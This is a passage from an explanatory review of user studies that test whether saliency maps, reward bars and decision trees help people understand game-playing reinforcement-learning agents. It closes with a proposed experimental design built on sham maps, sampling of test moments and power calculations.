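At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts, such as the agent's preference for enemies over friends, with 100 points for naming all four. People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored about 23 points higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005; the gap is calculated from the published analysis of variance). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

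The scoring may have favoured the reward bars. Participants earned a quarter of the points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars.

But the bars also helped people notice a less obvious flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random, and it still predicted large losses from doing so. Only eight people noticed that these predicted losses were exaggerated, and all eight had seen reward bars. The evidence for a special benefit of saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen the maps, but half of all participants had seen them, so this could easily be chance.

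The predictions were much less clear. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) reported them in more detail in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

| Moves | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices | At least 75% of people without explanations were right |
| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank was on the map | Both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without |
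| 6, 9, 11 | Simple reasoning was enough in at least one case | People without explanations did best, and people with both did worst |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than guessing (25%) |

People with saliency maps alone were the most accurate on five of the 14 moves, and one of the two groups with reward bars was the most accurate on five. These counts are weak evidence about which explanation is best, because with four groups, each would come first on three or four moves on average even if explanations had no effect. No group improved during the session.

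The result for enemy tanks is more informative. Many people expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, but it ignored tanks when it had other enemies to attack. None of its six types of reward was for tanks, which people could infer from the bars because they listed the rewards that did count. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

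Seeing both saliency maps and reward bars took a lot of effort. On almost every move, seeing both added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. This may be partly because they had four rows of saliency maps to look at, while the group with only maps had one. When they predicted what the next explanation would look like, 91% of their predictions mentioned only the reward bars.

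### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced amateur chess players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map made by one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

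Players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map. If each player tried all 15 puzzles and the researchers divided the 600 attempts equally among the four versions, the 95% confidence interval for this gain is roughly 5 to 26 points. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this interval suggests, because attempts by the same player or at the same puzzle are not independent.

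The result for Iyer and colleagues' formula is unclear. In the table, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map, but the text describes the maps as slightly better than no map. The paper also states that SARFA raised accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing methods, and neither number matches the table. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that object saliency maps either harm or help players.

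The puzzles also do not measure how well people understand an agent. A map that explains the winning move highlights the pieces involved, so a player can use it as a hint to find the solution without thinking about how the chess program Stockfish chose the move. This may make the maps useful for teaching chess, but the puzzle results do not show that they would help people predict an agent that plays badly or oddly.

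### Following a policy as a rule book

Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked them to work out its action in four situations, then rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Participants had all the rules in front of them and only needed to apply them. Someone who had never seen the game could answer every question correctly, because the tree tests only numbered features.

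The correct answer was the tree's action, which can differ from the action of the neural agent it imitates. Qian and colleagues also shortened the printed tree to three levels to make it legible, but the game scores they report come from the full tree. A person might therefore understand the short tree but not the full one that plays well.

The published questions do not fit the published tree either. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who saw a saliency map or only the game, so it cannot show whether the tree helped people more than another explanation would have.

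### Why success at one task need not carry over

In the study by Towers and colleagues, people who read a sentence stating the agent's next action identified the agent's goal little better than chance, since one move can serve several goals. The same sentence would give them a perfect score on a task that asked them to predict the next action, because it states the answer.

Knowing the agent's goal is not enough to predict its next move either. In the strategy game, the people who described the agent best were the worst at predicting three of its moves. Several targets can seem likely to lead to a high score, and a trained agent does not always choose the best one. A person also needs to know how the agent weighs each option and where its estimates are wrong.

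Finding a flaw can require much less information. The students who watched Breakout only had to notice that one agent depended on pixels outside the game. They did not have to know where it would move the paddle. A saliency map suits this kind of task because it shows which pixels influence the agent. It is less suited to identifying an agent's goal, because people still have to guess the goal from the highlighted object.

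SARFA appeared useful in chess but useless for identifying goals in Ms. Pac-Man, partly because the two studies asked people to do different things. Chess players already knew the goal and needed to find the important pieces, while people in the Ms. Pac-Man study could see which parts of the screen mattered but had to work out the goal. The studies also used different games, participants and kinds of image, so the difference in task may not be the only cause.

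Researchers still disagree about how well people do with explanations in general. Towers and colleagues include the study by Septon and colleagues among those in which people performed poorly but felt confident, while Septon and colleagues emphasise that reward bars significantly improved people's answers. Both can be true, since people given an explanation can do better than a comparison group and still be wrong much of the time.

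The table compares the studies by the question they put to people.

| Study | Question | Explanation and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues, 31 people | Which agent is more robust? | Videos with blur maps, after plain videos | Correct answers rose from 35.5% to 58.1% |
| Towers and colleagues, 100 people | Which of four goals does the agent have? | Four kinds of explanation, compared with guessing (25%) | Video 53.0%, SARFA map 22.5% |
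| Septon and colleagues | What does the agent prefer? | With or without reward bars, and two ways of choosing situations | Reward bars helped most |
| Anderson and colleagues, 124 people | How does the agent decide? | Object-level saliency, reward bars, both or neither | Both together scored about 23 points above neither |
| Anderson and colleagues, same people | What will it attack next? | Same four groups | No explanation was best throughout |
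| Puri and colleagues, 40 people | What is the winning chess move? | Three kinds of map or none | SARFA 72.4%, no map 56.7% |
| Qian and colleagues, 50 people | Which action do these rules give? | Decision tree, no comparison group | Benefit unknown |

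## Designing a study that can answer the question

The 2018 experiment showed people a map instead of the screen, and none of the later studies compared a real object-level map with a sham one. It is therefore still unclear whether an agent's saliency scores help anyone predict its moves. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) advise researchers to decide what an explanation is for and who will use it, then measure what people can do with it. For example, the users might know the rules of Ms. Pac-Man and want to predict the agent's next turn.

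### Three groups and a sham map

All participants watch the same clips, which stop just before a turn, and the last frame stays in view while they answer. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The screen group sees only the clips, the map group sees them with the object saliency map, and the sham group sees them with a map that shades objects arbitrarily.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
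|---|---|
| Map group and screen group | Everything the map changes, including how long people look and what they look at |
| Sham group and screen group | The effect of having any shaded picture |
| Map group and sham group | The effect of the agent's own saliency scores |

A sham map should look like a real one. A program can keep the real map's outlines but shuffle its shades among objects of similar size, so that a ghost might get the cherry's shade.

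*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) used sham saliency maps in a randomised trial with 1,058 people, who guessed ages from photographs of faces. People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. The error fell to 8.4 years when they saw a model's guess, and to 8.0 when they saw the guess with its real saliency map. The error was 8.7 years when the guess came with a random map that highlighted the background. The differences between the maps were not significant. If the researchers had compared only the real maps with people working alone, they might have credited the maps with a two-year gain that came mostly from the model's guess.

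A sham group cannot replace the screen group, because a sham map may mislead people and make the real one look good by comparison. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with useful explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") or none. In later puzzles without explanations, the average scores were 0.129, 0.102 and 0.110, respectively. Useful explanations did significantly better than empty ones, but not than none. The researchers also excluded 163 of 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, slow or full of mistakes. Such exclusions can change a result, so researchers should set the rules for them before collecting data.

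### Choosing the moments

Researchers should choose the moments by a stated rule before they see any maps. For example, they could record 200 games, list every junction with at least three open directions (counting the way back) and draw one at random from each game. The games need some randomness, such as occasional repeats of the previous action, or the agent may play the same game 200 times.

The next step is to separate the moments when the agent does what a person would do from the rest. In the first group, people can predict the agent's move from the screen alone, so a map has little to explain. To sort the moments, researchers can show the screens to a separate panel of players and ask which way they would go. A moment is *expected* if most of the panel choose the agent's direction, and *surprising* otherwise.

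The panel must not include the study's participants. If, instead of using the panel, researchers picked the moments at which the screen group did badly, they would include some at which that group was only unlucky. The map group would then seem to do better at the chosen moments even if the maps were useless.

Hase and Bansal (2020) dealt with a similar problem in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where they asked people to predict the output of classifiers. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs so that people could not succeed by giving the true answer. A game has no true answer, but a study can likewise include equal numbers of expected and surprising moments, so that a participant who always predicts the panel's favourite move gets only half of them right.

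If a study tests equal numbers of expected and surprising moments, its results need to be reweighted before they describe ordinary play. Suppose maps raise accuracy by 1 point at expected moments and 9 points at surprising ones. The average gain in the study is 5 points, but if 80% of moments in ordinary play are expected, the gain there is only 2.6 points.

### Keeping the answer out of the map

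A map computed only for the chosen action can reveal that action. To avoid this, researchers can show a map for every open direction, with the same shading scale and in a fixed order. If several joystick actions lead in the same direction, the program can use the one with the highest Q-value.

The table uses the earlier invented junction where the agent goes down, with the added assumption that the pellets and the cherry affect going up in the same way they affect going left.

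| Object | Score for down | Score for left | Score for up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets below | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cherry | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ghost above | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The published method would show only the scores for down. With all three maps, participants see the same directions whichever one the agent takes, so the selection of maps no longer reveals the agent's choice. They can also see that the cherry favours no direction and that the ghost counts against going up.

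Participants could still guess the agent's move without considering any particular object, because the chosen direction will often have the highest total score. Here the totals are 2.8 for down, 1.7 for left and −1.3 for up. The sham maps can control for this if the program shuffles whole rows, giving each object another object's scores for all directions. The totals then stay the same, so people who only compare totals will do about equally well with real and sham maps.

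In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues measured such leaks in written explanations of language models' answers. They counted an explanation as leaking if an observer could tell the answer from the explanation alone. They then calculated how much leaking and non-leaking explanations each improved the observer's predictions, and averaged the two gains.

For example, if explanations that leak the answer raise accuracy by 30 points and the others raise it by 2, the adjusted gain is the average, 16 points. But 15 of those points come from the leaking explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether such averaging solves the problem. Reporting the two gains separately is safer. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, showing a few extra participants the maps without the clip or the screen could reveal how much the maps give away.

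Another approach is to withhold explanations during the test. Hase and Bansal had people study 16 examples and make predictions, then study the same examples with explanations and predict again. This tests whether people have learned how the model behaves in general, but some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned. Practice may also have improved their second predictions, so a study like this needs a group that studies the examples twice without explanations.

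### The chance level

If a moment has m open directions, a guess is right with probability 1/m, and the chance level for the study is the average of 1/m over all its moments. With 10 moments that have two open directions, 20 that have three and 10 that have four, it is

(10 × 1/2 + 20 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/4) / 40 = 35.4%.

Using only junctions with three open directions gives a simpler figure, 33.3%. Either way, the researchers should publish the number of directions for each moment and say whether turning back counts as one. The correct answer should be the direction Ms. Pac-Man moves, because the agent sometimes pushes the joystick towards a wall.

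People can predict the agent's moves better than chance without understanding it, for instance by always guessing that it will keep going straight. The success rate of such simple rules is therefore also worth reporting.

### How many people and how many moments

Suppose that people average 57% without a real map, close to the 2018 screenshot group, and that a worthwhile map would raise this to 62%. Suppose also that individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

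n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 5² ≈ 90 people.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Three groups need about 270 people in total. If the researchers compare the map with both the screen and the sham, and halve the threshold to 2.5% for each test, they need about 110 people per group.

Asking each person more questions can reduce the number of people needed, because much of the spread between people's scores may be luck. If someone has a 57% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, their score has a standard deviation of 16 points from luck alone. If the 12 points in the example were all luck over ten questions, 40 questions would halve the spread to 6 points, and about 23 people per group would be enough. If people also differed in skill, the reduction would be smaller.

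These calculations support conclusions only about the moments in the test. To generalize to all the agent's turns, researchers must treat the moments as a random sample too, because a map may help at one junction and mislead at another. In the 2018 data, the gap between the groups varied across trials with a standard deviation of about 23 points. Removing the variation expected from having only 20 people per group leaves a standard deviation of about 18 points.

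With ten moments, that variation alone gives the average gap a standard error of 18/√10 = 5.7 points, however many people take part. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 1.8 points, which would take 100 moments even with unlimited participants. With 200 moments, about 185 people per group answering 10 questions each would be enough, or about 46 answering 40 each if the spread is due entirely to chance. Each moment should appear equally often in every group. Fewer moments may be enough when people can see the screen and the map together, since the 18 points come from an experiment that made them use one or the other.

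The analysis can handle people and moments together with a mixed-effects model:

ln( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = β₀ + βmᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + dⱼmᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i answers correctly at moment j, and mᵢ is 1 for the map group and 0 for the comparison group. The person's skill is uᵢ, and vⱼ is how easy the moment is. The map's typical effect is β, and dⱼ is how much more or less than usual it helps at moment j. Leaving out dⱼ means assuming that the map helps equally at every moment, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Hase and Bansal instead accounted for variation across people and test items by repeatedly resampling both.

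If the study finds no significant difference, it still needs a way to distinguish a useless map from an inconclusive result. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) decided in advance that effects within roughly 5 points either way were too small to matter. They would conclude that an explanation made no practical difference only if at least 95% of the probability lay within that range. In their first task only 35% did, so the result was inconclusive.

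### Accuracy, confidence and satisfaction

Participants should rate their confidence after each answer and their satisfaction at the end, and the researchers should analyse both separately from accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers treat such ratings as a useful complement to accuracy, since strong but wrong beliefs can leave people worse off than having no explanation would. They also suggest recording how long people take, although this is a noisy measure.

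The three outcomes often diverge. Lukassen and colleagues used two language models in place of people reading explanations of electricity forecasts. The explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy in any of five tasks, and a control with placebo text indicated that the increase came from the presence of text rather than its content. This result still needs to be tested with people, but *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews human studies in which empty explanations increased agreement with an AI system or led to misplaced trust.

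Satisfaction is no better a substitute for accuracy. When Chu and colleagues asked people how clear and reasonable the maps were, they gave the random ones 4.71 out of 7 and the real ones 5.37. In the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, test scores differed significantly between the groups, but satisfaction did not. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted a text classifier better after explanations they rated higher. A one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

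After their own survey, Towers and colleagues would ask more questions about each explanation, because asking four made the results sensitive to single mistakes. They would also add checks that participants are still paying attention.

### Whether prediction is the right test

Hase and Bansal defend prediction as a measure by arguing that people who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understand why it produces its outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats prediction as a special case of faithfulness. Towers and colleagues object that agents learn to maximise reward over a whole game, not at the next step. Gyevnar and Towers accept next-action prediction as one of several measures, each with drawbacks.

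| What people predict or identify | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Easy to check in any game | May be easy to guess, and says little about long-term plans |
| The agent's overall goal | Easy to score | Requires several agents trained for different goals |
| The next sub-goal | Suits long games | Researchers have no agreed way to establish the true sub-goal |
| A change that would alter the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

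Gyevnar and Towers also point out that if researchers ask users to predict the agent's next action, they can't test explanations that state that action, which some users may need. In a game with thousands of moves, a developer would also have to read hundreds of explanations to understand the agent's broader strategy.

These are good reasons not to judge every explanation by whether it helps people predict the agent's next action. But that test is fair for an object saliency map, because the map describes a single decision.

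A question about an altered situation comes closer to what the map measures. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an observer sees a language model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to another, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with it. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants could see the agent's move and its map, then predict what the agent would do if a ghost were in a different corridor. The researchers can find the correct answer by running the agent on the altered game. They should move the ghost rather than remove it, because the map already shows the effect of removing it.
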